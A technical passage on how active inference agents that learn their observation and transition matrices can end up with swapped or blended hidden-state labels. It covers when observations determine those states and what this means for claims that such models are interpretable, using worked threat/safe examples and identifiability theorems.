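The extra step is unnecessary if the agent observes rewards while it learns. Zhang and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, the permutation that aligns the learned observations and transitions also aligns the learned rewards. If retreating into the true safe state has always given a reward of 1, the agent assigns that reward to whichever position the safe state occupies in its model, whereas a reward table written beforehand keeps its original order. The distinction matters because one of the paper's reasons for recovering the arrays is to let people reuse the model for tasks with different rewards.

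Writing every preference over observations does not always avoid the problem either. Poschl (2025), in *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, describes an agent with several sets of preferences over observations. Each set belongs to a "value profile", which also contains a bias towards certain courses of action and a setting for how decisively the agent chooses. An assignment matrix $Z$ links the profiles to hidden states, and the weight on profile $k$ is

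$$w_k = \sum_s q_s Z_{sk}$$

where $q_s$ is the belief in state $s$. The preferences concern observations, but the choice between them depends on a state's position. If the threat/safe agent had a cautious profile assigned to position 1 and an ordinary one assigned to position 2, two alarms would give the cautious profile a weight of 0.972 with correct labels and 0.028 with swapped ones.

In Poschl's task, the relevant states are a volatile and a stable context. Swapping these contexts along with their rows of $Z$ would change nothing. A problem arises only if someone fixes $Z$ before the agent learns the contexts.

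### Beliefs passed between agents

Cooperating agents may exchange beliefs as well as observations. In *Belief sharing* (2024), each agent receives an extra observation generated from another agent's beliefs and interprets it through its own likelihood mapping. This assumes that the agents share a world and a model of it.

Suppose a correctly labelled threat/safe agent, the receiver, has heard one alarm from its own sensor, so its belief in threat is 0.889. A second agent has heard two alarms from a separate sensor and sends the receiver the name of the state it considers more probable. The receiver assumes such messages are right 90% of the time. If the sender's labels are correct, the message is "threat" and the receiver's belief rises to 0.986. If they are swapped, the message is "safe" and the belief falls to 0.47, even though the sender's evidence also pointed to threat.

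The receiver could avoid this by learning its likelihood mapping for messages instead of using a fixed one. A message is just another observation to the receiver, so after enough exchanges it could learn that this sender's "safe" usually accompanies alarms.

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) predicts that agents will come to share a generative model, or at least some factors of one, through their interactions. But agents that learn to understand each other may still not use names as people do. Two agents whose labels were swapped in the same way would exchange beliefs without difficulty, and both would mislead an operator who read their messages.

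### What proponents claim for readable models

People who read an agent's beliefs also depend on the names of its states, and some proponents of active inference present readability as one of its chief advantages. In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) contrast explicit generative models with "black box" neural networks. They say that the factors in a generative model are "explicitly labeled" and that a reader can see each one's contribution directly from the model's structure. At one level, they write, committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem", because an observer has direct access to the agent's beliefs and how they change. They also propose an interface, perhaps using a large language model, that would turn those beliefs into ordinary sentences.

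Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, claim two kinds of transparency for these agents. "Mechanistic transparency" means that every internal variable has a defined role in the probability calculations. "Semantic transparency" means that people can interpret the agent's states and preferences as something like beliefs and desires. They add that explanations improve further when each state variable corresponds to a meaningful feature of the environment.

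Learned matrices remain mechanistically transparent. However long the agent has been learning, a column of A still holds the probabilities of observations in one state, and an observer can still retrace the steps from belief to action. The matrices also remain semantically transparent in Wilson and colleagues' sense, because a probability assigned to position 1 still functions as a belief, whatever position 1 has come to represent.

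A designer who fills in the matrices can make each label fit its factor. If the agent learns the matrices, a label records what the designer intended, and someone has to check whether the learned factor matches that intention. Likewise, Wilson and colleagues' argument requires state variables to correspond to meaningful features, and blending or substitution can break that correspondence. Their worked example cannot show whether learning would preserve it, because they fixed the agent's transition beliefs by hand to match the environment.

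Direct access to an agent's beliefs is also less useful when the state names are uncertain. An observer can read the number 0.028 exactly and still be wrong about which state it refers to. The interface that Albarracin and colleagues propose could repeat this mistake in fluent prose. After two alarms, the swapped agent would report that it was 97% sure of being safe, because the interface would faithfully translate its stored numbers using the designer's list of names.

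Wilson and colleagues say that if an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause is in its beliefs, its preferences or its model's assumptions, since the decision mechanism always optimises the same quantity. The agent that prefers "safe" but advances towards threat does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Its predictions are accurate and its preferences are the ones the designer wrote, but the preferences are matched to the wrong learned states. An auditor who checked the predictions and the preferences separately could approve both.

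### Checking the names against the structure

Proponents reply, with good reason, that the structure can still be inspected even when the names need checking. Anyone who prints the swapped A matrix will see that the column called "threat" gives alarms a probability of only 0.1. A neural network trained on the same observations might not contain such a column.

Wilson and colleagues call the hidden states in their maze example only State 1, State 2 and State 3, and work out what they mean from the probabilities rather than from descriptive names. Going left or right leads to State 1, where the agent is equally likely to find cheese or a shock. Visiting the cue leads to State 2 or State 3, which produce different signals about where the cheese is.

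An interface could describe learned states in the same way. Instead of labelling a state "safe", it could report that alarms sound 80% of the time in that state and that it lasts ten steps on average. That description would be correct under any numbering, and an operator could use it to recognise the state as a threat without relying on the designer's list.

Reading columns takes more work as models grow, because A has a column for every combination of factor levels. Software can do some of this work by matching learned states to a reference. The person checking still needs to know, from a source outside the learned model, what a threat looks like in the observations.

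A rough idea of how often alarms occur with and without a threat may not be enough to show that a factor has the wrong name. Suppose threat and weather are both static and equally likely to take either level, and the probability of an alarm is 0.9 for threat in wind, 0.8 for threat in calm, 0.6 for safe in wind and 0.1 for safe in calm. With the right names, the alarm probability averages 0.85 under "threat" and 0.35 under "safe". If the factor named "threat" has come to track the weather, the averages are 0.75 and 0.45. Alarms are more common under "threat" in both models, so checking for that can't tell them apart. The checker would need a more exact idea of the alarm rates, or some occasions on which people know independently whether there was a threat.

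## When observations can determine the hidden states

Comparing a learned column with what people know about threats is useful only if the observations determine the column's numbers and leave only its name undetermined. This is true of some models, but in others no record of observations, however long, could distinguish the true matrices from a blend of them. A designer can often tell which case applies from the matrices that the agent has to learn, and can do part of the check using only the observations.

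### What a record of alarms can fix

In the threat/safe environment, suppose the designer knows that there are two hidden states and that both persist with the same probability $r$, but does not know $r$ or the alarm probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the states at positions 1 and 2. Three averages from a long record of alarms and silences are enough to calculate all three values, up to the order of the states.

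One average is the alarm rate, 0.45. Because the two states are equally common, it equals the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The other two are covariances, which measure how much more often alarms sound at both of two steps than they would if the steps were independent. Alarms sound at two successive steps with probability 0.3005, and independence would give 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so the covariance at lag one is 0.098. At lag two it is 0.0784. Observations at different steps are related only through the hidden state, so the covariance at lag $k$ is

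$$c_k = \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4}\,\lambda^k, \qquad \lambda = 2r-1$$

The 1/4 is the variance of a variable that takes the values 0 and 1 equally often. $\lambda$ is the second eigenvalue of B and gives the fraction of any imbalance between the two states' probabilities that remains after one step.

Dividing the lag-two covariance by the lag-one covariance gives $\lambda = 0.8$, so each state persists with probability 0.9. Then $(p_1-p_2)^2 = 4 \times 0.098 / 0.8 = 0.49$, so $p_1-p_2$ is either 0.7 or −0.7. Since the alarm probabilities in the two columns average 0.45, they must be 0.8 and 0.1, in one order or the other. The sign of the difference depends only on which state is labelled 1, and a longer record can't determine it because every covariance contains only the square of the difference.

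If the present state has no effect on the next one, $\lambda$ and every covariance are 0. The record then determines only the average of the two alarm probabilities, as in the earlier coin-toss example. The states do not have to persist, though. If they swapped nine times in ten, $\lambda$ would be −0.8 and the covariances would be just as informative.

Weak dependence between successive states is enough in principle but requires far more data. If each state persisted with probability 0.55, $\lambda$ would be 0.1 and the lag-two covariance would be 0.0012. Estimating that covariance with a standard error one tenth of its value would take about four million observations, compared with a few thousand when the states persist with probability 0.9.

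The designer also assumed that both states persist equally. Without that assumption, pairs of observations are not enough to determine the parameters. For example, threat could persist with probability 0.88 and safe with probability 0.92, with alarms having probability 0.879 under threat and 0.164 under safe. This model has the same alarm rate as the original and the same covariance at every lag, but the probability of three alarms in a row is 0.2258, compared with 0.2146 in the original.

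For any two-state chain, the missing quantity is a covariance of three successive observations. Let $x_\tau$ be 1 for an alarm and 0 for silence, let $\mu$ be the alarm rate, and let $t$ be the average of $(x_1-\mu)(x_2-\mu)(x_3-\mu)$. As long as $c_2$ is not zero,

$$p_1 - p_2 = \pm\sqrt{\left(\frac{t}{c_2}\right)^2 + \frac{4c_1^2}{c_2}}$$

The value of $t$ is 0 in the original model, which gives ±0.7 again, and 0.0112 in the lopsided chain, which gives ±0.714. The same quantities give the share of time spent in each state, and changing the sign swaps those shares along with the alarm probabilities. Three successive observations therefore determine everything about a two-state model of this kind except which state is which.

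### Three views of one state

The number three also appears in the general theory. Suppose a threat is present or absent for a whole episode, and an alarm, a camera and a motion sensor each give a yes-or-no reading. Given the true state, the sensors' errors are independent. Two sensors have four possible pairs of readings, but the probabilities of those pairs must sum to one, so only three can vary freely. That is too few to determine the model's five unknowns: the frequency of threats and two probabilities for each sensor. With three sensors, there are seven free probabilities and seven unknowns.

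A third sensor is needed even if the other two are made more detailed. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) traces this point to J. Kruskal, who noted that two-way tables from such models do not break down uniquely into classes. The table of probabilities for two sensors is a product of matrices, and inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors does not change the product. Some of the resulting factors are valid probabilities that describe blends of the true states.

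Kruskal's theorem gives a condition under which a third view rules these blends out. For each view, find the largest number $I$ such that any $I$ of the states have linearly independent observation distributions, meaning that none of those distributions is a weighted combination of the others. If there are $K$ states and the three views have values $I_1$, $I_2$ and $I_3$, the observations determine all the parameters up to the order of the states whenever

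$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \geq 2K + 2$$

provided that every state sometimes occurs. For two states, the right-hand side is 6 and no view can score more than 2, so each of the three sensors has to respond to the threat at least slightly. If the motion sensor behaves identically in both states, it scores 1, and the designer is back to two useful views.

Counting parameters is a weaker test, because a model can have fewer parameters than the joint distribution of its observations has free numbers and still not be identifiable. Allman and colleagues describe a model with three classes and four yes-or-no variables. It has 14 parameters, and the variables' joint distribution has 15 free numbers. However, the distributions that the model can produce vary in only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings typically produce the same distribution.

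Many results in this field are generic, meaning they hold for all parameter values except a set with zero volume. Allman and colleagues prove that $2\lceil \log_2 K \rceil + 1$ yes-or-no variables generically determine a model with $K$ classes, up to order. For the four joint states of threat and weather, five sensors are enough. A designer should still check the exceptions, because hand-chosen parameters are often equal, zero or symmetric, which can put them in the exceptional set.

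When an agent reads one alarm five times in an episode, the readings all have the same distribution, so only the number of alarms carries information. With $n$ readings per episode, the distribution of that number gives $n$ independent values. Four alarm probabilities and the frequencies of four states make seven unknowns, because the frequencies sum to one, so the agent needs at least seven readings per episode. It also needs many episodes, because the state doesn't change within an episode.

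When the hidden state changes, one sensor can supply all three views. Given the present state, the past observations, the present observation and the future observations are independent of one another. Allman and colleagues treat them as three sensors and apply Kruskal's theorem. This gives a new proof of a result that Petrie published in 1969, that hidden Markov models are generically identifiable up to the order of their states. For $K$ states and $M$ possible observations, $2k+1$ successive observations are enough if

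$$\binom{k+M-1}{M-1} \geq K$$

A model with two states and two possible observations needs three successive steps, as in the alarm calculation. A model with four states needs seven steps with an alarm alone, but only three with an alarm and a wind gauge that has two possible readings.

Petrie's conditions, as Allman and colleagues report them, are simple to check on a small model. Every entry of A must be above zero, and at least one state must give a different probability to each observation. The transition matrix must be invertible and have 1 as an eigenvalue only once. The model must also be "regular", which means roughly that the observations cannot be reproduced with fewer dimensions than there are states. The threat/safe model meets these conditions. A static model fails because its identity matrix has 1 as a repeated eigenvalue, and the coin-toss model fails because its B is not invertible.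 A model that fails may still have identifiable states. For example, an observation that never occurs in one of the states puts a zero in A but can make the states easier to tell apart.

### Checking the number of states

Allman and colleagues assume that the number of hidden states is known, and call this assumption crucial. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, estimate it instead from a table with a row for each possible past and a column for each possible future. Each entry is the probability of that past followed by that future. For the alarm record, with one step of past and one of future, the table is

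$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3005 & 0.1495 \\ 0.1495 & 0.4005 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is 0.098, the same as the lag-one covariance. The table therefore has rank two, the number of hidden states. In the coin-toss model the determinant is 0 and the rank is one, so a single state explains the whole record. Longer pasts and futures make the table bigger without raising the rank above the number of states. With real data no determinant is exactly zero, so Shaw and colleagues count the table's singular values above a chosen threshold. (A singular value of zero means that some rows or columns are redundant, and a small one means that they nearly are.)

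The rank equals the number of states under Shaw and colleagues' assumptions, but in general it can be lower. A rank higher than the number of named states is a clearer warning. If the designer has named two states and the table has rank five, at least five states are needed to produce the record, so no assignment of the two names can be correct. Many environments outside a simulation will need more states than the designer has named.

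### Conditions for a model with actions

Zhang and colleagues give conditions for recovering A and B when the agent also acts. Their main theorem covers models with at least as many possible observations as hidden states. The table below applies its conditions to the threat/safe model, where actions have no effect, and to the model from the previous section, where the agent retreats or advances. Weighted combinations in the table may include negative weights.

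| Condition | What to calculate | Threat/safe | Retreat/advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No column of A is a weighted combination of the others | Smallest singular value of A | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The same holds for the columns of B under every action | Smallest singular value of each B | 0.8 | 0 |
| Every action has some chance after every observation | Lowest probability of any action | No choice to make | 0.5 if a coin toss picks the action |
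| Every state keeps recurring, without a fixed cycle | Long-run share of the rarest state | 0.5 | 0.5 if a coin toss picks the action |

When all four conditions hold and the record is long enough, a single permutation of the states brings the learned A and every learned B close to the true ones. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the number of steps, so four times as much data roughly halves it.

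The same permutation applies to every action, so the state labels are consistent across the transition matrices. In the proof, the data for each action first yield a separate permutation, which would allow position 1 to mean threat in the matrix for retreating and safe in the matrix for advancing. Zhang and colleagues rule this out using the A that all actions share. With enough data, two different permutations could not both match its columns.

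The retreat/advance model fails because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the action, not on the current state, so both columns of each B are the same. Successive alarms are then independent once the actions are known, and the record determines only two numbers, the probability of an alarm after retreating (0.17) and after advancing (0.73). A quite different model, in which both actions always succeed and the alarm probabilities are 0.73 under threat and 0.17 under safe, fits the record perfectly. The earlier example assumed that the agent had learned its matrices accurately, but alarms alone could not have ensured this. Zhang and colleagues can replace the condition on each B with a weaker one on all the B matrices together, but the retreat/advance model fails that as well.

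B would be invertible if a failed action left the state unchanged, which Shaw and colleagues point out is how robot planners often describe failure. For example, if retreating succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, the chance of ending up in threat is 0.1 from threat and 0 from safe, so the two columns of B differ. The designer should therefore establish which kind of failure the environment has before relying on either version.

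For models with more states than observations, Zhang and colleagues replace the condition on A with one on sequences of $m$ observations. They require linearly independent columns in the matrix that gives the probability of every such sequence from each starting state, under some fixed sequence of actions. With the previous section's alarm probabilities (0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1) and flip probabilities of 0.1 for threat and 0.3 for weather, the threat-and-weather model with only an alarm narrowly meets this condition for sequences of two observations. The determinant is 0.006 in absolute value. Adding a wind gauge that reads "windy" with probability 0.9 in wind and 0.2 in calm makes A itself a four-by-four matrix with a determinant of 0.10.

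Such a guarantee covers the four joint states but not their labels. It also holds for an agent that keeps a separate B for each factor, if the environment has the same factored structure, but the 8 relabellings found earlier for such an agent remain possible.

A model that passes these tests may still need an unrealistic amount of data. Zhang and colleagues construct a family of models that meet their conditions on sequences, transitions, actions and recurrence, and in which no two columns of A are the same. Half the states in each model produce the same two observations with slightly different probabilities. Each size of model has two versions with different transitions, and they are almost impossible to tell apart until the record contains a very long unbroken run of those two observations. The number of steps needed to tell them apart grows exponentially with the number of states. By their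 formula, 5,000 steps would be too few for a model with 100 states, and 170 million would be too few for one with 200. The bound is trivial for most hand-built examples, which have only a handful of states, but a model with eight binary factors has 256 joint states.

An additional condition on the past excludes these cases. Different histories of moderate length must lead an observer to sufficiently varied beliefs about the present state. If every history leads to nearly the same mixture of states, later observations can reveal how the mixture behaves but not how each state in it behaves.

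### Two states that look alike

The condition that no two columns of A are the same needs a closer look, because a designer can break it without noticing. Suppose the threat/safe environment has a third state, a lull, which is quiet but often comes just before a threat. Alarms have probability 0.8 under threat and 0.1 in both of the quiet states. The initial prior is 0.4 for threat and 0.3 for each quiet state. With the states in the order threat, lull, safe, here are two possible transition matrices:

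$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.50 & 0.10 \\ 0.10 & 0.36 & 0.16 \\ 0.10 & 0.14 & 0.74 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{B} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.42 & 0.18 \\ 0.10 & 0.34 & 0.06 \\ 0.10 & 0.24 & 0.76 \end{pmatrix}$$

A lull turns into a threat with probability 0.50 in the left-hand matrix and 0.42 in the right-hand one. Reordering the states cannot convert one matrix into the other, yet both give every sequence of observations the same probability. For example, two silences followed by an alarm have probability 0.1275 under either matrix.

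The example follows a construction by Zhang and colleagues. It uses a matrix that mixes the two quiet states in the proportions 80 to 20 and leaves threat alone:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{B} = G^{-1} B G$$

The probability of a record is a product of alternating transitions and observations. An observation multiplies the weights of both quiet states by the same number, so mixing them before or after the observation gives the same result. Each $G$ therefore cancels with a $G^{-1}$. $G$ has no effect at the start because the quiet states are equally likely, and at the end it preserves the sum over states.

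This is blending, but comparing A's columns would not reveal it, because the two columns being mixed are identical. The test on sequences does not reveal it either. The model passes that test because the two states have different futures, with the probability of an alarm at the next step being 0.45 from a lull and 0.17 from safe. Other mixing proportions give more matrices that fit equally well. Zhang and colleagues prove that any learning method's expected error for at least one of two such models will never fall below half the distance between them. A warning system that relied on the belief in a lull would depend on which of these matrices the agent happened to learn.

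Identical columns rule out a general guarantee, but not every model with them is ambiguous. The construction works only if every state that can lead to one of the quiet states can also lead to the other. If the designer knows that some of those transitions never happen, the known zeros may prevent the mixing.

Shaw and colleagues reach a similar limit in a different way. In their models, the observation may depend on the action as well as the state, so two states count as alike only if they give the same observations under every action whose transition matrix is invertible. One such action that gives different observations is enough to tell the states apart. They explain that earlier methods worked on one action at a time and needed every state to have its own distribution of observations. Their own method pools the actions, which lets it recover the standard Tiger problem, where an agent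 must find out which of two doors hides a tiger.

States that remain alike form a group. With unlimited data, Shaw and colleagues' method recovers the probability of being in each group and of moving between groups, but its estimates for individual states within a group have no reliable meaning. They also present two three-state models that have different transitions but make identical predictions, which proves that no method can do better from a sequence of actions and observations. In the lull example, the agent can therefore learn a "threat" state and a "quiet" group, and the ambiguity does not affect a rule about the group as a whole. To tell a lull from safety, the agent would need an action or a sensor that gives different results in each.

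Their simulations show why good forecasts are weak evidence that learning has succeeded. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method they ran for comparison, consistently stopped at wrong matrices that still predicted observations correctly (a local optimum, discussed in the next section). Their own method found the right observation matrices but took longer to converge on the transitions. A planner rewarded for reaching a particular learned state in a simulated hallway performed poorly until there was enough data to learn the transitions.

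### When the agent chooses its own data

These guarantees do not carry over directly to an active inference agent, because they restrict how the agent selects actions while collecting data. In Zhang and colleagues' main theorem, the agent's choice of action may depend only on the current observation, and every action must keep some minimum probability. For models with more states than observations, the agent draws each block of actions in advance. Shaw and colleagues choose actions uniformly at random. An active inference agent instead acts on its beliefs, which depend on the whole history, and on counts that change as it learns. Zhang and colleagues say they can allow for a policy with a finite memory by treating the memory as part of the hidden state, but their analysis does not cover policies that adapt arbitrarily to the full history.

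Choosing actions based on beliefs does not by itself bias a comparison between models. Given the history, the probability that the agent chooses a particular action is the same whichever A and B are true, so this probability multiplies every candidate model's likelihood by the same factor and cancels out.

However, a test that ignores the agent's actions can give misleading results. In the original retreat/advance model, the next hidden state depends only on the action. Suppose the agent retreats after every alarm and advances after every silence. The probability of an alarm is then 0.17 after an alarm and 0.73 after a silence. The covariance is −0.139 at lag one and 0.078 at lag two, and their ratio of −0.56 suggests hidden states that tend to alternate, but the alternation comes entirely from the agent's rule. Shaw and colleagues' table has the same weakness, since counting frequencies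 gives correct entries only if the actions do not depend on earlier observations. For some other policies, reweighting the data can correct this.

An agent that stops exploring causes a more basic problem. The retreat/advance agent that prefers silence gives retreating the better score (0.48, against 1.71 for advancing), so it never advances if it always takes the better-scoring action. In the version where a failed retreat leaves the state unchanged, the agent soon reaches safety and stays there, with alarms sounding at 10% of steps. It then gets no further data about the threat column or about what advancing does. Any values for either would fit the rest of the record, however long it ran.

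Choosing actions at random helps only if the agent takes the unattractive ones often enough. Under the usual softmax rule, an action's probability falls exponentially with its score times a precision setting. This agent would advance at 23% of steps with a precision of 1, at 0.7% with a precision of 4, and about once in 350 million steps with a precision of 16. Every action has a nonzero probability at all three settings, but the size of Zhang and colleagues' error bound depends on the smallest of these probabilities, and at the highest precision the bound would be useless in practice.

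The extra term that rewards learning about A and B counteracts this, since an untried action is expected to provide more information. But its influence fades as the counts grow. The agent also calculates the term from its current matrices, so an agent that has already merged two states may expect to learn little from the action that would separate them.

A designer can avoid much of the difficulty by collecting data with random actions before the agent starts to pursue its preferences. Zhang and colleagues recommend randomising actions or combining data from several policies when some actions are rare. They add that a longer run makes up for a state that recurs slowly, but a state that the run can never reach requires restarting from different conditions.

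A separate stage can satisfy the conditions on the data, but it does not ensure that the agent's counting rule will use the data well. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee applies to matrices learned by any method, provided the data are nearly as probable under them as under the true matrices. In a simulation, the designer knows the true matrices and can calculate the difference in probability. Elsewhere, the designer can fit the same data from many starting points. If another fit makes the data much more probable than the agent's matrices do, the agent has not found the best available explanation, even if the observations were sufficient to determine it.

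## How Dirichlet updates choose, fix and blur the labels

An agent may learn the wrong hidden states even from a record of observations long enough to determine the right ones. It goes through the record once, turns each observation into fractional counts, and never revisits them. Its initial counts therefore strongly affect whether its states separate and which label each state gets.

### Two columns that never separate

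Suppose the designer of the threat/safe agent gives every entry of A a starting count of 1 to avoid prejudging anything. D is 0.5 for each state, and both states persist with probability 0.9. When the first alarm sounds, both columns give it a probability of 0.5, so the belief in threat stays at 0.5 and the agent adds 0.5 to the alarm count in each column. The columns are still identical, so the next observation also leaves the belief at 0.5 and changes both columns equally.

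After 100 observations, 45 of them alarms, each column has counts of 23.5 and 28.5, which gives an alarm probability of 0.452. The true values are 0.8 and 0.1, but with more data both columns approach the overall alarm rate of 0.45, and the agent becomes more certain of this blended estimate. This is a symmetric fixed point, because an agent that treats its states exactly alike continues to do so under the learning rule.

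If the agent also learns B, it loses the persistence that could have helped it separate the states. Its beliefs at two successive steps are both 0.5, and the rule for B multiplies them, so each transition adds 0.25 to every entry. With starting counts of 9 for staying and 1 for switching, the estimated probability of persisting falls from 0.9 to 0.57 after 100 transitions. An exact calculation would add 0.45 to each entry for staying and 0.05 to each entry for switching, which would leave the estimate at 0.9.

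### A tenth of a count

Now suppose the threat column starts with counts of 1.1 for alarm and 1.0 for silence, and the safe column with 1.0 and 1.1. The estimated alarm probabilities are 1.1/2.1 = 0.524 and 1.0/2.1 = 0.476. One alarm gives a belief in threat of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.524}{0.5 \times 0.524 + 0.5 \times 0.476} = 0.524$$

The agent adds 0.524 to the alarm count under threat and 0.476 to the one under safe, which brings them to 1.624 and 1.476. If the designer had given the extra 0.1 for alarm to safe instead of threat, these two counts would be swapped. Given the same observations afterwards, the two agents would continue to learn the same model, but with the names of the states swapped.

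This calculation uses the average probability in each column. Many active inference models use average log probabilities instead, as in Champion and colleagues' update for an approximate posterior. If a column has counts $a_1, a_2, \dots$ with total $a_0$, the average log probability of observation $i$ is $\psi(a_i) - \psi(a_0)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The agent then uses $\exp(\psi(a_i) - \psi(a_0))$ in place of $a_i/a_0$.

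| Starting counts and form of the update | Belief in threat after one alarm | New alarm count, threat | New alarm count, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra 0.1 favours alarms under threat, average probabilities | 0.524 | 1.624 | 1.476 |
| Extra 0.1 reversed, average probabilities | 0.476 | 1.476 | 1.624 |
| Extra 0.1 favours alarms under threat, digamma | 0.538 | 1.638 | 1.462 |
| Extra 0.1 reversed, digamma | 0.462 | 1.462 | 1.638 |

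The digamma form has roughly the effect of subtracting 0.5 from every count, so it exaggerates differences between small counts. With counts of 8 and 2 under threat and 1 and 9 under safe, one alarm gives a belief in threat of 0.930 instead of 0.889. With ten times those counts, the digamma form gives 0.893, and the choice of form hardly matters. Neither form helps the agent with identical columns, because both give those columns equal weight.

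The first alarm slightly narrows the gap between the two estimated alarm probabilities, from 0.048 to 0.046 with average probabilities. The gap widens later because alarms come in clusters. After one alarm the agent leans slightly towards threat, B carries some of that lean to the next step, and if another alarm follows, the threat column receives slightly more of the added count.

The gap's growth rate depends on the persistence in the agent's B. While the gap is small and B stays fixed at 0.9, each tenfold increase in the total count multiplies the gap by about 7.6 on average. If the estimated persistence has already fallen to 0.57, the factor is only about 1.15. When an agent learns both matrices from nearly flat counts, its estimate of the persistence in B may therefore fall too low before the columns of A have separated.

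### What an exact calculation would give

As Papastamoulis points out, exact Bayesian inference with a prior that treats the states alike gives every label the same posterior distribution, so it does not choose between the names. In the threat/safe model, a long record leaves two equally likely possibilities: the threat column is near 0.8 and the safe column near 0.1, or the reverse. Both columns therefore average about 0.45.

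The agent with flat counts also has 0.45 in both columns, but its posterior has a single narrow peak there, and it predicts an alarm with probability 0.45 whatever came before. In the exact posterior, 0.45 is the average of two sharply different possibilities, both of which predict that alarms cluster. After two alarms, each gives a third alarm a probability of 0.714, so the average prediction is also 0.714. A designer who sees only the average matrix can't tell these cases apart.

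The extra tenth of a count would make little difference to an exact calculation. It favours the ordering with more alarms under threat by odds of 1.43 to 1, so with a long record the posterior would put 59% on that ordering and 41% on the other. The counting agent cannot represent this split because it has a separate Dirichlet distribution for each column, so it cannot record that if one column is high the other must be low.

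Exact calculation of the posterior soon becomes impractical because, in general, each possible hidden path contributes its own term. With two states, 30 observations have more than a billion possible paths. Lee, Marin and colleagues (2008) do derive the exact posterior for a related case, a mixture of multinomial distributions.

A variational method replaces the exact posterior with the best match from a simpler family. Variational free energy heavily penalises an approximation that puts probability where the exact posterior has almost none. A Dirichlet centred on 0.45 is penalised in this way because neither ordering has a column there. Covering only one of the two orderings adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the free energy, regardless of the record's length. Putting both columns at 0.45 adds at least 0.08 per observation, because it ignores the clustering of alarms. After about nine observations,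 committing to one ordering gives the lower free energy, provided the agent's beliefs about the states are otherwise accurate.

This is why the switch usually appears between runs. If a programmer adds small random amounts to otherwise equal starting counts, about half the agents that learn the states will have them in the designer's order and half in the reverse. Each agent's matrices may look stable throughout. Papastamoulis notes that a sampler, by contrast, must jump between orderings to have converged.

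### Certainty that the data do not support

An approximation can also break the symmetry when it has no evidence with which to do so. *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning* works this out for two successive hidden states that tend to match. Suppose they differ with probability $\Delta$, each is equally likely to take either value, and there are no observations. The correct belief is 0.5 at both steps. An approximation that treats the steps as independent instead looks for a belief $\rho$, the same at both steps, that satisfies

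$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{\Delta}{1-\Delta}\right)^{2\rho - 1}}$$

The value 0.5 always solves this equation. If $\Delta$ is 0.1, as in the threat/safe model, 0.75 and 0.25 also solve it, and both have lower free energy than 0.5. An agent that minimised free energy would therefore become three-quarters sure of one state at both steps without having observed anything. The extra solutions appear when the persistence exceeds 0.881, which is slightly below the example's 0.9.

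An agent that only passes its belief forward through B avoids this error, and its belief stays at 0.5. The error can arise in agents that revise their beliefs about several steps together while treating the steps as independent, as in Champion and colleagues' scheme. If the columns of A were still flat, the false preference would give one column more counts than the other but the same proportion of alarms, so the favoured state number would still have no meaning.

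In larger models the approximation can also give the states content that the data don't support. Ghorbani, Javadi and Montanari (2018) begin *An Instability in Variational Inference for Topic Models* with a simple problem in which each item in a long list has a hidden value of +1 or −1 and the data are noisy comparisons of pairs of items. Reversing every sign leaves the comparisons unchanged, so the two values are interchangeable, much like the labels "threat" and "safe". When the signal strength is 1 or less, no method can estimate the hidden values better than chance in the limit of a very long list, so a sound posterior should be close to 50–50 for every item.

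The evenly balanced answer is a stationary point of the approximate free energy at every signal strength. Above a strength of one half, it is no longer a minimum but a saddle point, so the free energy decreases in some directions away from it. Between one half and 1, the approximation therefore settles on definite answers that are uncorrelated with the truth. Ghorbani and colleagues prove a similar failure for topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of a few unknown topics. They call it "particularly dangerous" because it suggests some certainty about estimates that are essentially random.

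Their proof covers data sets in which the number of documents and the number of measurements per document grow together. It does not show that a two-state agent with a long record would fail in this way, and for signals stronger than 1 the data do contain usable information. The result is still a good reason not to treat a confident separation of states as evidence that the states are real. In their analysis, a more accurate approximation from statistical physics, the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer free energy, removed the instability, but they say it needs further work before it is a reliable method.

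### Why a column ends up blended

If a learned column mixes two true states, the designer needs to know why, because the remedies have little in common.

Sometimes the blend fits the data as well as the true model does, as with the coin-toss model and the lull that looks just like safety. The agent then needs a new sensor, a new action or fewer state labels, rather than another run. Having too many states can cause the same problem. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) explains that a larger mixture can reproduce a smaller one exactly if some components merge or have zero weight.

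In other cases the observations do determine the states, but learning has stopped at a local optimum, a set of matrices that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. The expectation-maximisation runs in Shaw and colleagues' simulations ended this way. Young (2008), in *An Overview of Mixture Models*, warns that the likelihood of a mixture has several local maxima and strongly recommends starting from many different initial values. The flat agent's blend is a related case. It is a stationary point that a small change in the right direction would improve, but nothing in the update rule produces that change. Over 1,000 observations, the true threat/safe matrices have a log-likelihood at least 80 higher on average than the blend at 0.45. Refitting the data from unequal starting counts could reveal that gap.

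An agent that updates its Dirichlet counts as observations arrive has a harder time escaping a local optimum than a method that repeatedly sweeps through the whole record. Expectation-maximisation uses its latest matrices to reassign every observation on each sweep. The agent assigned its earliest observations when its matrices were least accurate, and it doesn't go back to revise those counts.

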